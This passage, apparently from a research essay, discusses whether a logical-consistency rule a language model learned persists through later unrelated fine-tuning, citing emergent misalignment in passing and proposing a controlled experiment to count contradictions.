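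Later training would therefore tend to preserve a rule where the new text is consistent with it and undo the rule where the text violates it. This argument doesn't predict what happens where the new text never involves the rule's subject. The weights still change as the model learns other things, and emergent misalignment shows that such changes can affect behavior in situations very different from the training examples.

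A direct test would take little computation by current standards. Researchers could take one of the models trained for logical consistency, fine-tune it on an unrelated task, and count its contradictions before and after. To avoid the limitation in the OpenAI experiment, they would need to compare it with a model that started from a similar level of consistency but had learned the same facts from labels, with equal computation and no logical rule.
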